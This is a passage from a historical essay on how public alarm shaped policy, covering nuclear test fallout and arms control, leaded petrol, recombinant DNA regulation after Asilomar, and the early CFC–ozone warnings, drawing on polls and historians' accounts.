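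On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) reports that the tests that spring spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of ocean and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen working 85 miles away. Japanese newspapers broke the story after the fishermen's boat came home. The number of American magazine articles about nuclear weapons jumped that year, three years before the main campaign group existed. This is fairly good evidence that concern arises on its own, since an accident and ordinary reporting were enough to get people's attention.

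Keeping that attention was harder, because nobody could see fallout once it had left the Pacific. The radioactive rain that fell on Chicago in 1955 looked like any other rain. Somebody had to measure the fallout and explain why it mattered, and scientists and citizens' groups did much of this over the next few years.

- In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. He lost the election.
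- In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling began to collect scientists' signatures for a test ban. He gave the United Nations more than 9,000 of them in January 1958.
- In November 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), with Cousins as a co-chairman, announced itself with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. A later one showed the baby doctor Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried."
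- In 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis began to ask parents for their children's milk teeth.

The baby-tooth survey worked because strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, behaves like calcium in the body. It passes from grass to cows to milk, and then into children's bones and teeth. A milk tooth forms around the time of birth and keeps the strontium it took up then, so a tooth shed at seven showed the fallout of seven years before. The committee eventually collected about 300,000 teeth, and every family that posted one took some part in the campaign. The survey's first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born during the early 1950s. They came too late to have started the alarm, as strontium-90 had already turned up in wheat and milk by 1959, and Boyer describes a "full-blown fallout scare" that year.

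The government also frightened people, for its own reasons. It ran air-raid drills in schools, and in 1961 President Kennedy went on television to urge Americans to build shelters. His administration then distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. When Gallup asked around this time whether fear of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans, 30 per cent described a general dread. Nobody can say how much of that dread came from Kennedy, SANE or the Soviet Union.

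By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt in testing that the nuclear powers had begun the year before. Boyer thinks the campaign "unquestionably" strengthened opposition to the tests, but that this opposition weakened whenever tension with the Soviet Union rose. The halt ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. Women Strike for Peace then organized protests by 50,000 women in sixty cities. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war. In August 1963, nearly nine and a half years after Castle Bravo, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all tests except those underground.

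### Fear and the number of warheads

The treaty ended most of the fallout but did not limit the weapons themselves. Public attention dropped almost immediately. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The change in opinion in Boyer's figures looks dramatic compared with the size of the arsenals. The American counts here are totals the Defense Department has since declassified, and the Soviet counts are outside researchers' estimates.

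| Year | Poll result | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 64 per cent listed war, "especially nuclear war", as the most urgent national problem | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| 1965 | 16 per cent did so | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| 1969 | 2 per cent put nuclear war among the two or three most important problems | 28,000 | 11,000 |

The first two poll figures may not be comparable, because Boyer takes them from different sources, a book about Americans' hopes and fears for the country and a collection of Gallup polls. If the 64 per cent were answering a question about what they feared, and the 16 per cent a question about the most important problem, part of the fall comes from the change of question. The 1969 result is easier to trust. Each person could give two or three answers, which should have made mentions of nuclear war more likely, yet almost nobody mentioned it, while 63 per cent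 named Vietnam. So attention to nuclear war was very low by 1969, but the fall from 64 to 16 per cent is not a reliable measurement.

Warhead counts are also a crude measure of danger. American warheads became smaller, and the total explosive force of the American stockpile peaked around 1960. The risk depends partly on how likely anyone is to use the weapons, and relations between the superpowers improved after 1963.

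Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, gathered the results of about 200 poll questions, asked since 1944, on whether Americans expected another world war within a given number of years. He compared 160 results from 1947 to 1963 with scores for how belligerent or conciliatory each side had been, which two other researchers had derived from the front page of the *New York Times*. The number of years in the question explained 70 per cent of the variation in the answers, and adding the front-page scores and a few other variables raised this to 90 per cent. Expectations of war rose with the Korean War, the Suez crisis and the Berlin crisis and eased in quieter periods, so the public was following the news of international tension, whether or not anybody was campaigning.

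After 1963, pollsters almost stopped asking Americans whether they expected a world war, which is a small sign of fading interest. But in the spring of 1976, well into the period that Boyer calls apathetic, 43 per cent of the half of a national sample who were asked expected the United States to fight in one within ten years. Mueller thought that expectations had generally been lower since 1963, and he showed that small changes in wording could shift these answers a great deal. Even so, the 1976 result is hard to square with a public that had stopped being afraid. Fiske found that most beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little since 1945. The main exception was that people had become more pessimistic. About 40 per cent rated their own chance of surviving such a war as poor in the 1950s, compared with about 70 per cent by 1983.

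Concern about nuclear war seems to have mostly persisted after 1963, even though the issue's salience collapsed. People had stopped thinking about nuclear war unprompted, but when asked, they still thought it would kill them.

### Why attention faded

Boyer first argues that two popular explanations for the fall in concern are insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people numb themselves to a threat too large to face. Others blamed the Pentagon and the arms industry for lulling the public. Both may be partly right, but people had as much reason to numb themselves in 1960 as in 1970, and the arms industry was powerful in both years, so neither explains why concern fell in between.

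He offers five reasons of his own. The treaties made the danger look smaller. With the tests underground and civil defence winding down, people saw fewer reminders of the bomb in their daily lives. Officials' enthusiastic promotion of nuclear power as the "peaceful atom" drew attention away from nuclear weapons. Nuclear strategy became a specialism that outsiders could not follow, and its central idea, deterrence, was that large arsenals would prevent a war. Lastly, Vietnam drew the attention of the press and activists. SANE's board agreed in July 1966 that Vietnam "must receive the major emphasis" until the war was over, and three years later the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

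These reasons don't all fit the timing. Attention was already falling by January 1964, when the editor of the *Bulletin* remarked on it, but the big escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965. Nuclear power gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and the government did not make much public use of deterrence theory until later in the decade. The easing of the Cold War and the end of visible testing are therefore the most likely causes of the initial drop. The other reasons better explain why attention stayed low for another fifteen years.

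Antinuclear protest continued abroad after the treaty. An estimated 200,000 people joined Easter marches in thirteen countries in 1962, and half a million did so in twenty countries in 1964. But marchers are a small and unusual part of any public, and the British movement faded soon afterwards too.

The activists also probably weakened their campaign by focusing on fallout. They chose it because it could reach children through their food, and it gave them a demand that governments could meet. Once governments met it with the 1963 test ban treaty, the campaign lost its most persuasive evidence. According to Boyer, the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The earlier period included nearly three years without any tests, but testing plainly continued after the treaty. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological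 blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts this kind of decline in concern, but Downs expected people to become discouraged when they saw the cost of a solution, whereas here they seem to have believed the problem was solved.

### The freeze campaign and *The Day After*

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her "freeze" was easy to explain and required neither side to disarm first. Antinuclear activism had begun to revive in the late 1970s, but it became a mass movement only after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. His administration pursued a large arms build-up, and its officials talked loosely about fighting a nuclear war. Hundreds of thousands of people rallied in New York in June 1982. Crowds were even larger in Europe,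 where the United States planned to station new missiles. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives an estimate of five million demonstrators across many countries in the autumn of 1983.

The campaigners had a proposal ready, and the new government's statements and weapons gave people a reason to listen. The movement probably would not have grown so large without both. Arsenals had grown throughout the 1970s without a movement of that size forming.

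On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to about 100 million people. Psychologists and political scientists knew the date well in advance, so they had time to prepare, and they carried out dozens of studies. Some researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast, some compared viewers with non-viewers, and a few ran experiments. They used samples ranging from single classrooms to national surveys, and asked their questions minutes to months afterwards.

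Fiske reviewed the results and found that people thought about nuclear war more after the film. They became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival, and some studies found that they worried more. But the extra attention faded within several weeks. Studies repeatedly found no change in what people thought about arms control or defence spending, or in whether they believed their own political actions could make a difference. Viewers did not send large numbers of letters to the White House or Congress. Some phoned an antinuclear group or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information.

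Both of the main study designs mix the film's effect with other influences. The press had been full of argument about the film for weeks, so comparing people before and after the broadcast also measures the effect of the publicity. Non-viewers, who were exposed to the same publicity, also thought more about nuclear war afterwards. Comparing viewers with non-viewers is unreliable because viewers chose to watch and may already have been different. Fiske concluded that the publicity did more than the film to draw attention to nuclear war.

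The finding that attitudes didn't move is solid, but it supports only limited conclusions. About 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase, and the film showed the effects of a war without proposing any policy. An older study had similar results on a smaller scale. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which made them more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war. Fiske reports no effect on their policy preferences, whereas Boyer says the students became more resistant to the idea of nuclear war. Studies of reactions to a single film also don't test what years of campaigning can do to opinion.

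Fiske found that activists were only somewhat more opposed to nuclear weapons than the average citizen. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and in believing that people like them could help prevent it. This suggests that a movement might have more effect by encouraging that attention and belief than by increasing opposition to the weapons. A film can get people to think about nuclear war often for a few weeks, but the belief that they can help prevent it probably takes an organisation, and friends who belong to it.

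### How far the campaigns changed policy

Lawrence Wittner, author of *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a three-volume history of the movement, gives it much of the credit for arms control and for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. An article on the History News Network makes a similar case for the test ban. It says that Cousins "brokered" the treaty and wrote part of Kennedy's June 1963 speech at American University, which called for better relations with the Soviet Union. Cousins did carry messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but diplomats negotiated the text, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both leaders. They also gave up little, since they could continue testing underground. If Cousins made the difference, he did so through elite advocacy, although Kennedy might have been less willing to work with him if he had not led a large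 public campaign.

In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) compared more than 500 opinion surveys with four American arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980, and concluded that public opinion had influenced decisions at every stage. He argued that support of 60 to 69 per cent could prevail even against powerful government agencies, and that support of 70 to 79 per cent made the political system act. He also found no evidence that the public took its views from experts and officials. People reacted to events as the media reported them, which fits Mueller's results.

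The freeze is hard to reconcile with Graham's thresholds, because it had 77 per cent support and never became policy. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not, and Reagan opposed it throughout. In 1984 the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states. Voters had plenty of other reasons to prefer Reagan, and many who told pollsters they supported a freeze voted on those instead.

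Reagan's policy did change. In November 1981, after huge protests in Europe, he proposed that both sides give up their medium-range missiles there. Talks on long-range weapons began in June 1982. In December 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that protest helped push several American presidents, including Reagan, into negotiations. Other historians, Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, leave the movement out and portray Reagan as a man who had always hated nuclear weapons and sought to abolish them out of conviction.

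Both could be true, because a president who privately wants to negotiate may find it easier to start when crowds are demanding it. White House records show that Reagan's staff saw the freeze as a serious threat and worked both to defeat it and to take over its appeal, which is unlikely if it had no political force. The case that protest shaped the 1987 treaty is weaker. By then the American movement had shrunk, and the Soviet Union had a leader willing to accept terms his predecessors had refused. David Meyer, a sociologist who studies protest, describes the times activists forced nuclear weapons onto the agenda as "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort, which seems about right for the 1980s. The protests probably brought the talks forward, but there is much less reason to think they determined the terms the two governments agreed on.

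## Leaded petrol: an early warning followed by forty quiet years

Leaded petrol raised the amount of lead in the blood of nearly every American child, yet for about forty years hardly anybody argued about it in public. That is hard to reconcile with an assumption often made by those who advise waiting, that people will notice a real danger once it hurts someone.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors (GM) chemist, found that a little tetraethyl lead stops engines from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Alcohol worked too, and Midgley had praised it to other engineers, but it promised much less profit. GM, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive. They kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature to avoid alarming people.

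Doctors had known for centuries that lead damages the brain and nerves. In October 1922, before the new fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, asked GM whether it had considered this. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, quotes Midgley's reply that the company had thought about it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Herbert Needleman was a leading critic of leaded petrol, so the account is not neutral, though it draws heavily on letters from the time.

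### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In late October 1924, workers who made the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more men had died at a DuPont plant and a GM laboratory. Reporters from the *New York Times* uncovered over 300 poisonings at the DuPont plant, which workers called "the house of butterflies" because of the insects they imagined there. Newspapers printed headlines such as "Mad gas claims third victim" above pictures of men in straitjackets. New York and several other places banned the sale of leaded petrol.

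Up to this point the public response had worked well without a campaign, as an accident and ordinary reporting had led to alarm and bans within weeks. But the dead men had handled the concentrated additive, so the companies could say that drivers and pedestrians would never be exposed to anything like it. They also blamed the workers for carelessness. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that appeared to show no danger from exhaust. GM had paid for the experiments, and Ethyl had obtained the right to approve drafts. Other scientists objected that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

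Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had turned down GM's invitation to study the additive. In a speech in April 1925, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". The *New York Times* covered the speech, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, so the public could have read the warning.

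The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington that May, which lasted less than seven hours. The companies argued that the fuel was essential to American industry and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Henderson and several others replied that the sellers should have to prove it was safe. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that nobody could control conditions across a whole country the way a company might inside a factory. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the nation should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

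Ethyl agreed to keep leaded petrol off the market while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause slow poisoning that its study could not detect, and urged the government to continue the research, but the Public Health Service never did. Sales resumed in 1926, and by 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive.

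### Why the alarm did not return

At the doses most people received, lead made children a little slower to learn and less able to concentrate. Neither parents nor doctors could see that a child had lost five IQ points. In the 1960s doctors treated blood lead as high only above 60 micrograms per decilitre (μg/dl), and most children were far below that. When lead did make children obviously ill, the usual source was paint. Researchers also had no children with little lead in their blood to use as a comparison. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, note that practically every American child then had more than 10 μg/dl, so scientists could not identify the effects of lower levels until lead began to be removed from petrol.

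Leaded petrol was therefore an extreme case of an unobtrusive issue. The factory deaths had briefly made it visible, and once they were out of the news there was nothing left to photograph. Fallout also became less visible after 1963, but the test ban had ended most of it, while the lead in the streets kept increasing.

Any new warning had to come from experts, and most of them worked for the industry or were funded by it. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and GM conducted and paid for all the research on the additive for the next forty years. The leading researcher was the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory funded by GM, DuPont and Ethyl. He compared men who handled the additive with other men at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and mostly harmless. When critics said the second group had been breathing the same fumes,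 Kehoe tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them, their food and their utensils. He took this as confirmation, but it showed only that the farmers had also been exposed to lead from some source.

This arrangement was very stable because the burden of proof after 1926 lay with the critics. Almost nobody was paying for studies that might have shown that leaded petrol hurt people, and the industry could cite the lack of evidence as a sign of safety.

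The counter-campaign mostly stopped worries about leaded petrol from reaching the public. Henderson lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil after he criticised the research. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered rival fuel sellers, who had the strongest commercial reason to warn the public, to stop saying that Ethyl's petrol was dangerous. Reporters had few independent findings to report, and the companies hardly needed advertising to change anybody's mind.

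The evidence that these years were quiet is stronger for officials and scientists than for the public. Needleman and Gee say that lead virtually disappeared as a public health issue for about 35 years, but they offer no polls, and some drivers may have worried privately.

### How the question reopened

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had been trying to date the Earth. He kept finding stray lead in his samples and decided to trace its source. He measured lead in deep-sea fish, ancient mummies and Greenland ice, which preserves a dated record of the air above it. In 1965 he reported that people were exposed to about 100 times as much lead as was natural. Needleman and Gee also report that people's bodies contained 600 times the natural amount. Everybody carried lead because everybody was contaminated, and Patterson pointed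 out that Kehoe had confused this "normal" level with a "natural" one.

The journal sent Patterson's article to Kehoe for review, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson refused research money offered by Ethyl representatives, then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. But in 1966, although there was no popular movement against lead, Senator Edmund Muskie invited both men to testify at hearings on air pollution. Patterson attacked the Public Health Service there for relying on the industry's data.

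Lead-free petrol came partly from the broader environmental movement. Public concern about pollution helped to produce the Clean Air Act of 1970 and a new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). GM announced that it would meet the Act's limits on other pollutants by fitting its cars with catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so the EPA had to ensure that new cars could get lead-free petrol, regardless of what anyone believed about lead's effects on children.

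Older cars would have gone on burning leaded petrol for years, so Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, two young EPA employees, drafted a second rule to reduce the lead in their fuel on health grounds. The industry said the rule was unnecessary because converters would solve the problem anyway. The federal health department also opposed it, partly because specialists in lead paint feared losing attention and money. During the oil shortage of 1973, a full-page newspaper advertisement showed a barrel pouring oil down a manhole and claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

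The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force the EPA to decide. In October 1973 the court gave the agency thirty days, and in December it issued the rule. Ethyl and other companies sued and won at first, but lost on appeal in March 1976. The EPA had deliberately based its case on newer evidence about lead in street dirt and household dust rather than on Patterson's findings. The industry had spent years attacking those findings, and they were hard to tie to a particular amount of lead in petrol. Bridbord and Hanson say the rule "almost did not happen". They are describing their own achievement, but their account of how few officials supported them is believable.

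Needleman published his best-known study in 1979. Like the St Louis fallout survey, it used milk teeth, which keep a record of past exposure. He collected teeth from more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had IQs about five points lower on average. A five-point fall in a whole population's average roughly doubles the number of severely handicapped children and roughly halves the number of exceptionally gifted ones, though the industry called the difference small. The study appeared three years after the courts upheld the EPA's rule, so it cannot have started the phase-out, but it strengthened the case for finishing it during a decade when the government was trying to loosen regulations.

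| Year | Average blood lead of American children (μg/dl) |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 13.7 |
| 1991 | 3.2 |
| 2000 | 2.0 |

That is a fall of 85 per cent. Cuts to the lead in food cans and paint contributed, but the main cause was probably the removal of lead from petrol, because blood lead closely followed the amount used in petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, that amount fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995.

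Public concern about lead seems to deserve little credit for its removal from petrol. Americans were worried about dirty air in general, and the law that followed gave the EPA its powers and put converters on cars. Advocacy made a difference at particular points, above all in the lawsuit that set the deadline. Without it, converters would probably still have removed most of the lead, but more slowly.

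### Germany and Britain

Germany cut the permitted lead in petrol in 1972 and again in 1976, on scientific advice. There was little public pressure for the cuts, according to Nigel Haigh, a contributor to Needleman and Gee's chapter. Japan had acted earlier, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, moved more slowly. In 1981 its government agreed to match the German limit but rejected lead-free petrol.

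A new group called CLEAR, backed by a millionaire, then ran a publicity and lobbying campaign. In April 1983 an official commission recommended that all new cars run on lead-free petrol, and the government accepted within half an hour. Haigh attributes the speed to CLEAR and an approaching election. The same government had decided the opposite two years before, so this reversal is the best evidence in the history of leaded petrol that a public campaign changed a government's position.

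CLEAR could not bring lead-free petrol to market alone. Britain needed a change in European law, and officials in Brussels were unenthusiastic until Germany, alarmed by its dying forests, decided it wanted catalytic converters. Europe adopted the necessary law in 1985. Erik Millstone, another contributor, says that even Britain's 1987 tax break for unleaded fuel was meant to promote catalytic converters rather than to protect children.

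### How typical the case is

The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of such histories. For the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), Harremoës, Gee and colleagues asked specialists to identify the first credible warning about each of fourteen hazards, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs, and what governments did next. The second, published in 2013, added more cases, including leaded petrol.

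Delays between warning and action are often very long, but their length depends on what counts as action. The collection by Harremoës and colleagues dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain first regulated asbestos dust in factories in 1931 and banned the material in 1999, so the delay was either 33 or 101 years. In the United States, the EPA's health rule on leaded petrol came 51 years after Clark's letter, and the phase-out ended 73 years after it. If the bans of 1924 count as action, the delay was two years. In a preface to the collection, the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than whether trusted information was available. If he was right, spreading the facts would often not have been enough to bring about action.

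These cases cannot show how often warnings fail, because the 2001 volume included only hazards where they had failed. Searching backwards from a known disaster will usually turn up someone who predicted it, but not the people who were equally confident about disasters that never came. The editors did ask industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Many of the writers, like Needleman, had also worked on their subjects for years, so they were knowledgeable but hardly detached.

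The second collection, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to fill the gap. It examined 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and accepted only four, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. That conclusion depends heavily on their definition, which counted a case only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists were later highly confident that it was harmless. About a third of the 88 were real risks. Another third didn't qualify because the science was still unsettled, which doesn't show that the worry was justified. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine didn't count either, because no government restricted the vaccine, although frightened parents refused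 it.

A better comparison for public concern is Allan Mazur's study of 31 health alarms that became public controversies in the United States between 1948 and 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he judged 18 to be valid and 13 mistaken. Alarms that someone had worked to publicise were as likely to be true as the rest. Alarms that came from ordinary research at a scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners, but there was almost no independent research of that kind on leaded petrol between 1926 and 1965.

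## Recombinant DNA and CFCs: warnings before any visible harm

Recombinant DNA and CFCs are the strongest examples in favor of raising an alarm early. In the early 1970s, scientists warned about each before anyone had shown that it caused any harm, and the United States acted on both warnings within four years. The danger turned out to be slight for recombinant DNA and serious for CFCs.

### How the biologists went public

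Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. The first worries concerned a plan by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Part of the plan was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about eighty scientists in Sicily that summer arguing about the hazards over beer until midnight, but the public heard about neither the call nor the debate.

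In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made joining DNA easy. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and to publish that request. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. He already had reason to worry. TIME's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that some scientists requesting materials from Stanford had been planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

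In July 1974 Berg's committee held a press conference and asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everybody complied.

About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Sixteen reporters could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting ended. On the third evening a lawyer explained what the scientists might owe if somebody got hurt, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they agreed to go ahead with safeguards,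 and only four or five people voted against the final statement. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, and many would also need bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. It issued its full guidelines in June 1976, almost three years after the Singer–Söll letter.

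### From Asilomar to Cambridge city hall

TIME says that newspapers paid little attention before Asilomar and then printed scare headlines. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH for most of the controversy, recalls that the reporters who attended wrote mostly respectful stories. Both could be right if the scare stories came from papers that had not sent a reporter, but neither account includes a count of articles or a poll. Either way, the scientists' disclosure must have started the public controversy, because nobody had fallen ill and the experiments looked to outsiders like any other work with bacteria.

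The scientists had been discussing germs that might escape, but the public's worry was somewhat different. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, many other people saw recombinant DNA as the start of genetic engineering of humans, an idea that had frightened and excited people since the 1960s. In 1975 the *New York Times* connected the research with "armies of obedient slaves".

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, shows that dissident scientists did much to bring about the best-known local dispute, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA. It had advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local paper without mentioning the technique, and hardly anyone came. Some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to hear the argument. Members of Science for the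 People, a left-wing group of scientists, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. In June 1976 a Boston weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years.

After Vellucci held hearings, the council stopped the research for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council agreed, and prohibited only research that needed the highest level of containment. Ordinary citizens who had studied the question for months reached a position fairly close to the scientists', which counts against the fear that public involvement must produce extreme rules.

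### The bills that failed

By the spring of 1977 a federal law seemed almost certain. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described near consensus that one would come, with only its breadth and strictness still unsettled. Many researchers had themselves urged Congress to set uniform national rules, according to Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, but they changed their minds when they saw Senator Edward Kennedy's version. It would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported.

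Scientists then lobbied hard against the Senate bill. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that some of them had been among the first to warn of the risks. They said new findings had persuaded them the work was safe. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Harvard lobbied in the House for a clause that would override stricter local rules, and The Harvard Crimson reported that a congressman asked the university's lobbyist to draft a bill. None of the bills became law, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978.

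The effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from that of the evidence, because the evidence was the lobbyists' main argument. But those who wanted a law had no accident to cite, and each year without an accident weakened their case.

Local residents worried again whenever a laboratory moved into a new neighbourhood. When a biotechnology company wanted to open in Somerville, next to Cambridge, in 1981, 200 residents came to a meeting. An alderman asked how they were supposed to feel "if five years ago this was frightening to people of your background". The company went elsewhere. In 1982 a technician at another company, Biogen, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge, and city officials asked pointed questions. Yet nobody turned up that year to oppose Biogen's expansion. Scheffler attributes the change partly to the promise of jobs and tax revenue, so the absence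 of harm doesn't fully explain why people calmed down.

National awareness may never have been very deep. About a decade after the controversy, 39 per cent of American adults had not heard of genetic engineering, according to a survey reported in Agres's *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*.

### Whether the alarm was worth its cost

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that researchers had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. They accepted that, on the best current evidence, the people who had seen no risk were right. Safeguards cannot explain the lack of documented harm, because by then most of the experiments were unregulated.

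The alarm did slow some researchers down. Harvard biologists had to borrow space at other laboratories while theirs was under construction, and one of them, Walter Gilbert, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British centre for biological warfare research. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he was already calling for an end to the moratorium. Distillations quotes Berg as saying in 1977 that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again.

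By 1995 Paul Berg and Maxine Singer thought that scientists had gained from the episode, because they had avoided a restrictive law and officials could loosen the guidelines as evidence came in. This is a fair defence, though it comes from two of the people who raised the alarm. The moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. The strict rules that followed probably held back more research, but nobody seems to have worked out how much.

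Other critics thought the Asilomar conference did not go far enough. In an open letter to the participants, Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The organisers circulated the letter but held no formal discussion of it. They also left the ethics of altering plants, animals and people off the agenda. Berg and Singer say they did this deliberately, because time was short and such uses seemed remote. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in three and a half days, but it left the public's main question unanswered. Some of the same unease returned in later disputes over genetically modified food.

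### Spray cans and the ozone layer

CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they are neither poisonous nor flammable. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The gases are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which breaks down ozone in a chain reaction. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer.

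The ozone loss was too small to detect, even with instruments. *Resources* reported in its account of the aerosol debate that CFCs had by then destroyed an estimated 0.5 per cent of the ozone, while natural fluctuations could be 5 per cent either way. The evidence of danger came only from laboratory results and computer projections.

The paper attracted little notice until September 1974, when Rowland and Molina held a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFC releases. Newspapers and television then covered the story. In November the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the group that had sued over leaded petrol, petitioned for an immediate ban on spray cans that used the gases (*Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

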